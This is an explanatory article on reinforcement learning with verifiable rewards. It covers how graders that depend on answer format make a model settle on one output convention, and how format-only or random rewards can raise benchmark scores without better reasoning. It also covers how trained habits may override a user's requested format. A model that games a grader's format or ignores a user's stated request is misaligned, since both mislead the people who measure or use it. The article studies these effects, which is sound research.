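# A benchmark's house style in reinforcement learning: how rewarded output conventions take hold and whether they persist with real users

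## How can a reward depend on the form of an answer?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For language models, the score often comes from a second model that estimates what people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an ordinary program instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open family of language models, introduced the name. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the method as judging outputs against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

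An automatic grader has to find the answer in an output before it can check it. Developers therefore decide where the answer must appear or what format it must take, and a correct answer that doesn't comply may get no reward. An output convention is a rule like this about the form of an output rather than its content. A benchmark is a set of tasks with an automatic grader, and its house style consists of the output conventions the grader relies on, whether or not the tasks mention them.

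### The training loop

Suppose a model is being trained on a school word problem: a baker fills 3 trays with 6 rolls each, so how many rolls are there? The correct answer, stored in an answer key, is 18. The training software sends the problem to the model as a prompt and samples one or more outputs, each a worked solution of a few sentences. An extractor, a program that searches text for the final answer, pulls a number out of each output. The software compares that number with the key and assigns a reward based on the result. An update then changes the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, and the process repeats with the next prompt.

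*Tulu 3* follows this pattern closely. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems like the baker's, its extractor takes the final number in the output. A match with the key earns a reward of 10 and anything else earns 0, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program can verify. The form is the task itself in the instruction prompts, where it changes from prompt to prompt, but it is only a means of reading the answer in the mathematics prompts.

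A common rule for the update step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards with one another. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used it with 16 outputs per question to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They define the advantage of output i as its reward, less the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

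A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of output i. The update makes outputs that scored above the group mean (positive advantage) more probable and those that scored below it (negative advantage) less probable. When all the outputs in a group get the same reward, every numerator is zero, so that group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, adds a small constant to the denominator.

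The formula doesn't record why an output scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same value. When an output scores above its group's average, training therefore reinforces its arithmetic, its phrasing and the box around its answer together. The book also notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage on questions where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. One readable answer among many unreadable ones is thus strongly reinforced.

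### Four conventions

In mathematics, the final answer is usually marked either with `\boxed{18}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it, or with `#### 18`, which puts it after four hash signs. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained pairs of models that differed in this choice. One prompt ended "Let's think step by step and output the final answer after '####'", and the other asked for the answer within `\boxed{}`. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes the same loop for models that take images as input, also with the prediction in a box, the reasoning between tags and a yes-or-no reward.

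In programming tasks, the reward can depend on function names and file paths. Guo and colleagues graded competition programs by running them against predefined test cases, which only work if the program follows the interface they expect. In a hypothetical example, if the tests call a function named `count_rolls`, a program that names it `total_rolls` stops with an error even though its arithmetic is right. Similarly, if the grader opens `/output/result.json` but the model saved its correct figures in `/output/answer.json`, the grader finds no file.

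The fourth kind concerns how a model asks for a tool. A coding agent is a language model that can search, edit files and run commands, and the software around it (the harness) has to recognise each request in the model's text. One harness might accept only a structured object such as `{"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "bread"}}`, while another might accept only `search("bread")`. Both forms request the same search, but the tool never runs if the harness doesn't accept the form used. A mistake of form can therefore stop the work halfway, not just hide its result.

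### Three ways form enters the reward

A developer can reward form directly. Guo and colleagues added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for outputs that enclosed their reasoning in designated tags. If each reward is either 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the tags scores 1, the same as a right answer without them. A developer can also penalize form. *Tulu 3* penalized any response that reached the length limit without an end-of-text marker by 10 points, regardless of its content.

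A gate, by contrast, rewards a correct answer only if it is in the required form. The training reward of Chang and colleagues is an example. The program searches the last 300 characters of the output for the last match to the required convention, strips commas and dollar signs, and compares what remains with the key, character by character. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, including a correct answer under the other marker. The gate is stricter than its purpose requires, since `#### 12.0` fails when the key is 12. The same researchers also trained models on a reward that tested correctness without requiring the marker, so automatic grading does not need a gate.

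One system can reward form both directly and through its accuracy check. Guo and colleagues gave a bonus for using the tags, and for mathematics problems their accuracy reward also relied on the answer being in a specified format, such as a box. Describing the reward as "accuracy plus format" can therefore understate how much of it depends on form.

A reward can also depend on form unintentionally, when the extractor misses answers written in other forms. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. When asked for a runner's average speed, a base model (one before reinforcement learning) ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ended with `\boxed{B}`. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only the box marks the first one wrong.

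Where an extractor looks for an answer depends largely on which code a team copied. Lyu examined four public extractors that can read multiple-choice answers. Two read only the last box. A third checks the box first and then searches the text for a letter, except on one benchmark, where it reverses the order. The fourth looks for a line of the form "Answer: X". A model that ends with such a line passes the fourth extractor but fails the first two with the same answer. Lyu ran these extractors on finished models, where a miss lowers the reported score, but in training the same miss produces a reward of zero.

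Even a loose extractor makes the reward depend on the form of an answer. A program that takes the last number in the text will extract 3 from "There are 18 rolls on the 3 trays", even when the answer is 18. Chang and colleagues found this error in real outputs on two GSM8K problems, where a last-number extractor picked a quantity copied from the question instead of the correct answer before it.

Even when the extractor finds the answer, the comparison can go wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the key says 1/3. They cite an analysis of one mathematics dataset in which more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. Misplaced answers may not account for all of these errors, because rule-based checkers can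 also reject equivalent expressions, such as 12/36, that are in the right place.

A gate and a blind extractor have the same effect on the update step, since both assign zero to a correct answer in the wrong form. Whoever adds a gate has written the requirement down, but a blind extractor's zeros may be mistaken for a long time for a model's inability to do mathematics. Verma therefore lists the extractor and the format reward among the first things to inspect when a training run earns no reward.

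### Conventions that the prompt leaves out

A prompt may not tell the model which convention the reward depends on. Lyu gave each model each multiple-choice question under two prompts that differed in one sentence. One asked for a single letter inside a box, and the other made no request about form. A model that omits the box fails to follow an instruction only under the first prompt, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives it no credit under either.

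Finding out whether a model was told to use an output convention requires looking at its full input, not only the question. Chat models usually receive a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text and that the user may never see. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the base models in Lyu's study, the default system message contains an instruction to put the final answer in a box, so even the supposedly plain prompt included that instruction.

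During training, the model can learn an unstated convention only through the reward. Outputs that happen to use it score higher, and the update makes them more common. When the prompt states the convention, the model may learn to put the answer where the prompt asks, or it may learn to put the answer in a box whatever the prompt asks. As long as every training prompt asks for the box, both habits earn the same reward and look the same on the training curve and in any test with the same format, so distinguishing them requires a prompt that asks for something else.

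### Three measures of one response

Suppose the prompt poses the baker's problem and asks for the answer after `####`, and the model responds, "Each tray holds 6 rolls, so there are 3 × 6 = 18 rolls. The answer is `\boxed{18}`." The number is correct, but the model put it in `\boxed{}` instead of after `####`.

Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only in the required form. A strict reader searches for `####`, finds none, and marks the response wrong. Lenient accuracy counts correct answers in other forms too. The lenient reader of Chang and colleagues takes the value after `####` if there is one and otherwise falls back on the last number in the text, so it finds 18 and marks the response correct. Request adherence leaves correctness aside. It is the share of outputs that use the convention the current prompt asks for, and this response does not. The three measures come apart in other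 ways when the ending changes:

| End of the response | Strict reader | Lenient reader | Uses the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{18}`, with no `####` | wrong | correct | no |
| `#### 18` | correct | correct | yes |
| `#### 17` | wrong | wrong | yes |
| `#### $18` | wrong | correct | yes |

The problem in the last row is common enough to distort a score. Before any reinforcement learning, one of the models that Chang and colleagues tested put a currency sign between the hash marks and the number in 150 of 1,319 responses. Their strict reader for evaluation could not parse these responses, but their adherence test accepted them. A low strict score can therefore result from wrong arithmetic, failure to follow the requested format, or an added currency sign.

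Lenient accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on how the reader chooses among several candidate answers. In one case from the same study, a model derived −50, put −50 in a box, and then wrote `#### 50`. It followed the requested format but reported the wrong value. A reader that scans the whole response can still give credit for the boxed answer, but a person or program that takes the answer from the requested place would get 50. A high lenient score therefore doesn't guarantee that a user gets a usable answer.

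A grader has to find the answer in one fixed place, so a model that always writes it there is easy to grade. A user may have good reasons to want the answer somewhere else, and may say so in the prompt. When does a convention that helps with grading become one that the model follows even when a user asks it not to?

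## Why does training settle on one convention?

Training has to make a convention more common than its alternatives before a model can carry it into conversations where nobody asked for it. A grader that accepts only one form directly favors that form. Models also converge on one form when the grader accepts all of them, for less obvious reasons.

### One group of eight outputs

Suppose GRPO samples eight outputs for the baker's problem. Two give the correct answer in a box, two give it without a box, and four are wrong. If the extractor reads only boxes, two outputs earn 1 and six earn 0. The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The advantages are then:

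correct and boxed: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

all others: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update discourages a correct answer without a box as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer. If the extractor could parse every form, four outputs would receive a reward of 1, the mean and standard deviation would each be 0.5, and every correct output would get +1. The table compares the two graders, assuming that two of the four wrong outputs also had boxes.

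| Outputs | Number | Advantage of each, boxes only | Advantage of each, every form accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 2 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Correct, unboxed | 2 | −0.58 | +1 |
| Wrong, boxed | 2 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Wrong, unboxed | 2 | −0.58 | −1 |
| Total for boxed outputs | 4 | +2.31 | 0 |
| Total for unboxed outputs | 4 | −2.31 | 0 |

With the boxes-only grader, a correct boxed output gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are also correct and boxed. If it is the only one among eight, its advantage is about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. When boxes are very rare, however, most groups contain none and don't push the model toward using them. Once every output has a box, the rewards differ only by correctness, so they no longer favor the box, but they don't bring the other forms back either.

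### When the grader accepts every form

The zeros in the last column depend on the example's assumption that boxed and unboxed outputs are equally likely to be correct. Under that assumption, both forms have the same expected advantage. Advantages within a group always add up to zero, so this shared expected advantage is zero, and so is the expected push toward either form.

A particular group can still push the model towards one form by chance. If a model boxes half its outputs at random and four of the eight answers in a group are correct, the group favours neither form only when the correct and wrong answers contain equally many boxes. This happens in about 27% of such groups, and the other 73% favour one form. These effects cancel on average, but they may not cancel within a single training run, because each update changes the probabilities from which the next group is sampled.

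Form may also be correlated with correctness. If only one of the four wrong outputs in the example had a box, two of the three boxed answers would be correct, compared with two of the five unboxed ones. The totals would then be +1 for the boxed outputs and −1 for the unboxed ones, even though the grader accepts both. This could happen even if the box didn't help with the arithmetic. For instance, a model might have learned to box answers from a carefully edited collection of solutions, and so reproduce the collection's careful working when it uses a box.

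When a model settles on one convention under a grader that accepts them all, the cause must be sampling noise, a difference in accuracy between the conventions, or some feature of the update that this simple count leaves out.

### What the mode-collapse theorems prove

A model that could give several equally good outputs but gives almost only one has undergone mode collapse. Much of the theory concerns training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what the model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. For the usual version of the penalty, the ratio between the probabilities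 of any two outputs would be:

P(y₁) / P(y₂) = [P_ref(y₁) / P_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

Here P_ref is the probability under the reference model and R is the reward. If both outputs earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and training leaves the ratio unchanged, whatever the value of β. A model that boxed 60 of its correct answers for every 40 it left unboxed would still do so after training. For equal rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training preserves an existing imbalance, not that it creates or enlarges one. The paper's title may suggest more than this. They count a solution as diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability, so a reference model that prefers one correct form 15 to 1 leads to a collapsed solution by their definition.

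When two outputs earn different rewards, even a small difference can greatly change their relative probability. With a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a common setting, the ratio of the better output's probability to the other's grows by a factor of more than 10⁴³. Under a boxes-only grader, a correct boxed answer earns one point more than a correct unboxed one, so even with β = 0.05 the formula multiplies the ratio of boxed to unboxed answers by about 485 million.

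The same formula shows how much a difference in accuracy can matter when the grader accepts every form. Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly in one format and 30% in another, and training changes only how often it uses each. The formats then have average rewards of 0.4 and 0.3, and the gap of 0.1 is enough for the first to take over almost completely. Holding accuracy within each format fixed is a strong assumption, however, since training normally raises it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning strategies are unlikely to have exactly equal rewards in practice, and that the equilibrium under the usual KL penalty then has this exponential form. It also argues that two alternative penalties fail to prevent collapse.

 

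The formula also describes an ideal distribution that a given model may be unable to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports toy experiments with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random starting models with β = 0.02, training raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6% but left almost no variety. The trained models' average distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), although there were bigram models that averaged 0.36. The bigram model that best covered the ideal distribution by another measure had more variety but produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

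### Does a common form grow faster?

Theorems about where training ends don't establish how it gets there, and published analyses of the path differ. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training as a smooth flow in which the probabilities of outputs with equal advantages grow by equal proportions. Under GRPO, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct outputs therefore stays constant in expectation. But noise from finite batches makes the ratio wander, and nothing pulls it back. The paper's equation for this noise has the same form as the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift, in which one of several equally fit variants eventually takes over by chance. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so larger batches should slow the drift.

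In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) use a different model of the update and reach a stronger conclusion, that the more common of two correct outputs extends its lead even without noise. They give each possible output its own adjustable score and convert the scores into probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent then changes each score in proportion to the output's probability times its advantage. If two correct outputs have probabilities of 30% and 10%, the first one's score rises three times as fast.

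Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same kind of feedback for GRPO without a KL penalty. They first prove that a model scores the maximum whether it always gives one correct output or spreads its probability over all of them. Sampling then pushes the model toward one output. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the one with an initial lead took nearly all the probability, and when all outputs started equal, an arbitrary one won. A form that becomes rare is also seldom reinforced, because the update can only reinforce outputs that were sampled. With groups of eight, a form with a probability of 1% appears in fewer than 8% of groups.

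Neither kind of analysis describes a language model exactly. A model has no separate score for each output, and the internal features that lead it to write a box are shared across thousands of different problems. Outputs that are rare before training also don't always stay rare. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on easy chess puzzles mostly amplified moves the model already preferred, but on hard puzzles it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent. The theory therefore shows several ways convergence can happen, but experiments are needed to determine which ones matter.

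### Models trained from scratch on three formats

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, ran the most informative of these experiments, because they controlled everything their models had read. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text mixed with up to three collections of worked problems:

- TinyGSM solves each problem in a Python function named `simple_math_problem()`.
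- OpenMathInstruct1 also uses Python, but places the code between special tags and adds a boxed answer.
- OpenMathInstruct2 explains the solution in ordinary language and boxes the answer.

The function name and the tags let the researchers count how often a model used each format. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise, and nothing added for format. Most runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that compares each output's reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average.

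A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), which is also when its accuracy rose most. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell toward the end of training.

The most common format at the start didn't always become dominant. One model was trained on TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1. Before reinforcement learning, it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format in 62% of its outputs and the TinyGSM format in 28%, but within an epoch TinyGSM was dominant. Feedback from frequency alone would have favoured OpenMathInstruct1, so something else must have outweighed it. Accuracy is the obvious candidate, since the small models usually did best in the TinyGSM format.

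Accuracy doesn't explain every run. When the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight passes, the new model began with similar shares of the two formats and was again more accurate in TinyGSM, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1. Its accuracy fell near the end of training and finished below that of the four-pass model. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a failure of reinforcement learning. From each of the two starting models, training with GRPO settled on the same format as training with PPO. That makes bad luck in sampling a less likely explanation and suggests that the extra passes had changed how easily training could strengthen each format, even though the initial shares looked much the same.

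The format that won also depended on model size. After initial training on the same three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, which had been its least common format and was less accurate than TinyGSM at the start. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater ability to solve problems in words. If they are right, the outcome depends partly on how much accuracy in each format can improve during reinforcement learning, so a measurement taken beforehand can't reliably predict it.

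These formats differ in more than appearance. A model that writes Python leaves the arithmetic to the computer that runs the code, which greatly helps a small model, so switching to TinyGSM is partly switching to a better method. The choice between single and double quotation marks is closer to a pure output convention, because Python accepts both and the choice does not affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained one model on TinyGSM alone and tracked the quotation marks in its docstrings, the descriptive notes at the top of Python functions. The model used a mixture at first and came to use single ones consistently. This may have been chance, or single quotation marks may have been correlated with other features of successful programs.

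### What slowed the convergence

A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety under PPO. With a coefficient of 0.01 instead of the usual 0.001, the model trained on all three collections still mostly used the TinyGSM format but gave some answers in ordinary language. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and its success rate over 64 attempts no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001, which suggests that 0.001 was already too weak to preserve the other formats.

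The direction agrees with the formula of GX-Chen and colleagues. If one format is two percentage points more accurate than another, the formula multiplies its odds over the other by about 485 million when β is 0.001, but only by about 7 when β is 0.01. The formula doesn't explain why GRPO converged on TinyGSM even with the higher coefficient. Zhao and colleagues suspect the reason is that their GRPO software adds the penalty to the loss, while their PPO software subtracts it from the reward. GRPO was also less stable. In one run, the model seemed to be settling on ordinary language, then switched to TinyGSM while its accuracy temporarily collapsed.

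Expert iteration produced only a mild shift toward one format. In each round, the researchers sampled 64 new solutions per problem, kept the distinct correct ones, and trained the original model to imitate them. Restarting from the original model each time probably limited how far a preference could build up. The restart may matter a good deal, because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict a winner-takes-all collapse for STaR, a similar method in which a model learns from its own correct answers. Expert iteration was also less accurate, staying below 45% on GSM8K over three rounds, while PPO reached 60% from the same starting model.

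All these measurements concern the format a model used by default, not whether a request could bring a lost format back.

### A style that came back

A format that disappears from a model's outputs may still be available to it. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to imitate 690 long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems. They then applied GRPO and sorted the model's outputs by style during training. After about 100 steps, the style it had used before the imitation stage returned. A shorter style, resembling the step-by-step solutions supplied with the problems, held steady at around 20% of outputs.

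The KL penalty can't have caused the return to a more compact style, because Chen and colleagues left it out. Their reward may have contributed, because it gave zero to any response over 4,096 tokens, and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions tended to write long ones. A more compact style would then have increased the reward even if the reasoning was no better. The reward was also zero for answers without a box, so it allowed different styles of reasoning but only one way of marking the answer.

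Styles could also change abruptly. On logic puzzles, a habit of writing "Wait" before reconsidering a step vanished between training steps 20 and 40, during a surge in advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small amount of imitation training temporarily switches a model's style rather than replacing it. One small model is limited support for such a broad claim, but the result is evidence against treating a style's disappearance as proof that the model has lost it. Each of their updates pooled 1,024 outputs from 128 problems, so even a style that appeared once in a thousand outputs would have been sampled about once per update.

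The same study suggests why markers at the end of an answer might change early. Chen and colleagues tracked which positions in a response had become least probable under the starting model. These were near the end at first and moved toward the beginning as training continued. They argue that the value of an opening depends on whether the model can finish well, so the opening gets a clear signal only later. A box around the final answer is near the end of the response, where the signal arrives first.

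### When different problems reward different strategies

Training doesn't have to end in a single habit. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two ways of solving problems in an unfamiliar arithmetic, where arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. One was to work forward through the operations, which suits the problems that gave a starting value and asked for the result. The other was to undo the operations in reverse order, which suits the problems that gave the result and asked for the starting value.

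The researchers first trained models to imitate forward solutions only, backward solutions only, or a random mixture. All three reached about 80% accuracy. The mixed model did no better than the others because it chose a method at random and often chose badly. During GRPO training on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the mixed models learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95% on both kinds of problem in all three runs.

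When 90% of the training problems favoured working forward, about 90% of the model's outputs worked forward, but it still used the backward method where that worked better. Counting methods without looking at the problems would have wrongly suggested that working forward was starting to displace working backward. Some of the convergence that other studies report could likewise reflect a one-sided set of training problems.

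Krishnamurthy and colleagues' setup differed from that of *Echo Chamber* in what the reward depended on: the better method varied between problems, and the wording of each problem showed which kind it was. With a benchmark's house style, the same marker usually earns the reward on every problem. In their own example solutions, the answer always comes after `####`, whether the reasoning runs forward or backward. The models therefore had a reason to learn when to change their method, but not when to change the marker.

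## How do format rewards affect the learning of content?

A model can learn the marker as a single habit because every problem uses the same one, but it has to learn the mathematics bit by bit. A small calculation shows how a single reward covers both, and experiments that reward only format show where it holds and where it fails.

### A model with two probabilities

This model is an illustration, not a description of a real training run. Suppose an output is correct with probability p and in the required form with probability q, independently, and earns 1 only if it is both. The expected reward is pq. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a convenient scale for measuring how hard training pushes on a probability, because they can rise or fall without limit. The push on content is the rate at which the expected reward rises with the log-odds of being correct. The push on form is the same rate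 for the log-odds of using the right form:

push on content = q × p(1 − p)

push on form = p × q(1 − q)

form / content = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales both pushes equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. For a model that gets 70% of answers right, the values are:

| Share in the right form (q) | Push on content | Push on form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 3.0 |
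| 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.175 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.17 |

The training signal for form is stronger than the signal for content as long as the model gets the form right less often than the content. Once nearly every output has the right form, the signal for form almost disappears. Learning the form also makes the content easier to learn, because fewer correct answers score zero for being in the wrong place. By this point, the signal for content has grown almost tenfold.

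The model assumes that form and correctness are independent and that the same training pressure changes both equally. But a formatting habit shared across answers may be much easier to change than thousands of separate calculations.

### Rewarding form alone

If the reward ignores correctness, it doesn't train the model to produce correct content. Accuracy measured by a grader that requires the format should then rise until the grader can parse nearly every answer, and stop improving after that.

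In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward for answers in valid mathematical format. For about 15 steps, accuracy was nearly the same in both runs. After 100 steps, the format-only run had barely improved further. Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the total improvement to the early phase.

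They repeated the comparison on other models. The scores below are averages over three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), and the last column shows the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before | Correctness reward | Format reward only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
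| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

Small differences in this table mean little because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a single problem moves the average by about a point. But a few problems can't explain a range from 44% to 101%, so how much a format reward can achieve depends heavily on the starting model.

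Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their format reward was 1 whenever the checking program could parse a final answer, right or wrong. With about 1,200 training problems, this reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 65.0%, while a correctness reward raised it to 73.6%. When the model trained with the format reward on only one problem, repeated to fill each batch, accuracy was almost the same, at 65.4%. This would be expected if the model was learning a habit that any problem could teach.

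The habit probably involved more than putting the answer in a box. Wang and colleagues noticed that about 40% of the untrained model's responses to MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent a response from ever reaching a final answer. The rate was about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Rewarding a readable answer therefore also rewards finishing, which directly helps correctness. This breaks the independence assumption and may explain why Qwen2.5-Math models gain so much from format rewards.

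Wang and colleagues also checked whether their one-problem run with a correctness reward had merely moved existing answers into boxes. They used another language model to look for a correct answer anywhere in each response. It found one in 35.8% of responses before training and 70.6% after 60 steps, so more of the responses did contain correct answers. The ordinary grader's figures were similar, at 36.0% and 69.8%.

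Some of this improvement requires no training. Putting one solved problem in the prompt raised the same model to 59.0% on MATH-500. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat this kind of prompting before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

### Is the reward for form doing the work?

A rise in accuracy under a format reward doesn't prove that the format caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 for any response with something in a box. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. But random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, so a reward with no information about format or content raised accuracy more than the format reward did. Outside the Qwen family, weak and meaningless rewards often left scores flat or lowered them.

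Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit of writing Python code while reasoning, even though nothing ran the code. Before training, answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more during training on the meaningless rewards. Anything that strengthens a model's dominant habit can therefore raise its score if answers that show the habit are more often correct.

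Researchers still disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a habit. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which counts format-only rewards among the spurious ones, proposes that training makes the model retrieve memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open but reports evidence that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

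Neither explanation seems to account fully for Xin and colleagues' results. They used no answer key and rewarded only format and moderate length, with the length reward highest at half the maximum length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 56.8, compared with 53.0 under the correctness reward. It still averaged 55.0 with clipping off, and it also improved on tests released after the model.

Models that already follow instructions should gain less from a format reward, because q is high from the start. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this baseline for six such models on five benchmarks. All 30 scores rose, but the average gain was only 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH-500. It was 5.6 points on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Five of the six models started GPQA below 25%, the score expected from guessing among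 four options, so unreadable answers may have lowered their initial scores.

Even these modest gains may not come from learning the format. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with random rewards, its final scores were within half a point of those from the format reward on every benchmark. An experiment that rewards only format therefore needs a control with random rewards as well as one that rewards correct answers.

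### What changes inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined a model's internal activity as well as its scores. Du, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a gated reward, which required a correct number inside either a box or a pair of answer tags. They saved the model every 50 steps up to step 600, for 13 checkpoints including the start.

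At each layer, this model represents its current position in the text as a list of 1,536 numbers. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild each list by adding a few patterns from a large dictionary. In this study, the dictionary held 12,288 patterns, called features, and the autoencoder used 32 of them for each list. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text where it is most active.

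Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activity from all the checkpoints and then froze it, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. This lets them measure how the average activity of the same feature changes during training. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at the start would be unrelated to feature 500 at the end.

Most of the change was in about ten features and was largest near the model's output. The features that grew were active on arithmetic operators, the boundaries of typeset mathematics, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that shrank were active on the objects and units in a problem and on connecting phrases. About 86% of the total growth had occurred by training step 50. Not all of this change can be called formatting, because arithmetic operators are part of a calculation as well as its layout.

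To find out whether these features affected the answers, Du and colleagues added the ones that had grown to the untrained model's activity while it was writing. This is called steering, and it leaves the weights alone. The results at the best strength were:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Uses a box or answer tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Untrained, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
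| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering in random directions had no comparable effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, but in these results the steered model slightly outperforms the trained one. The safer conclusion is that steering reproduced the change in form. The results don't establish that it improved the mathematics, because the 95% intervals for lenient accuracy overlap widely (20% to 36% for the untrained model and 26% to 42% with steering).

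These figures also allow a check on the p-and-q model. If form and correctness are independent, strict accuracy should equal lenient accuracy times the share of answers in the right form. For the trained model this gives 16.4%, close to the measured 17.5%. The other assumption fits much less well. With p = 0.275 and q = 0.092, the p-and-q model predicts a push on form only 1.25 times as large as the push on content, but in log-odds form moved about 15 times as far as lenient accuracy. That ratio is imprecise because lenient accuracy changed so little, but it suggests that form is learned first mainly because it is easier to change.

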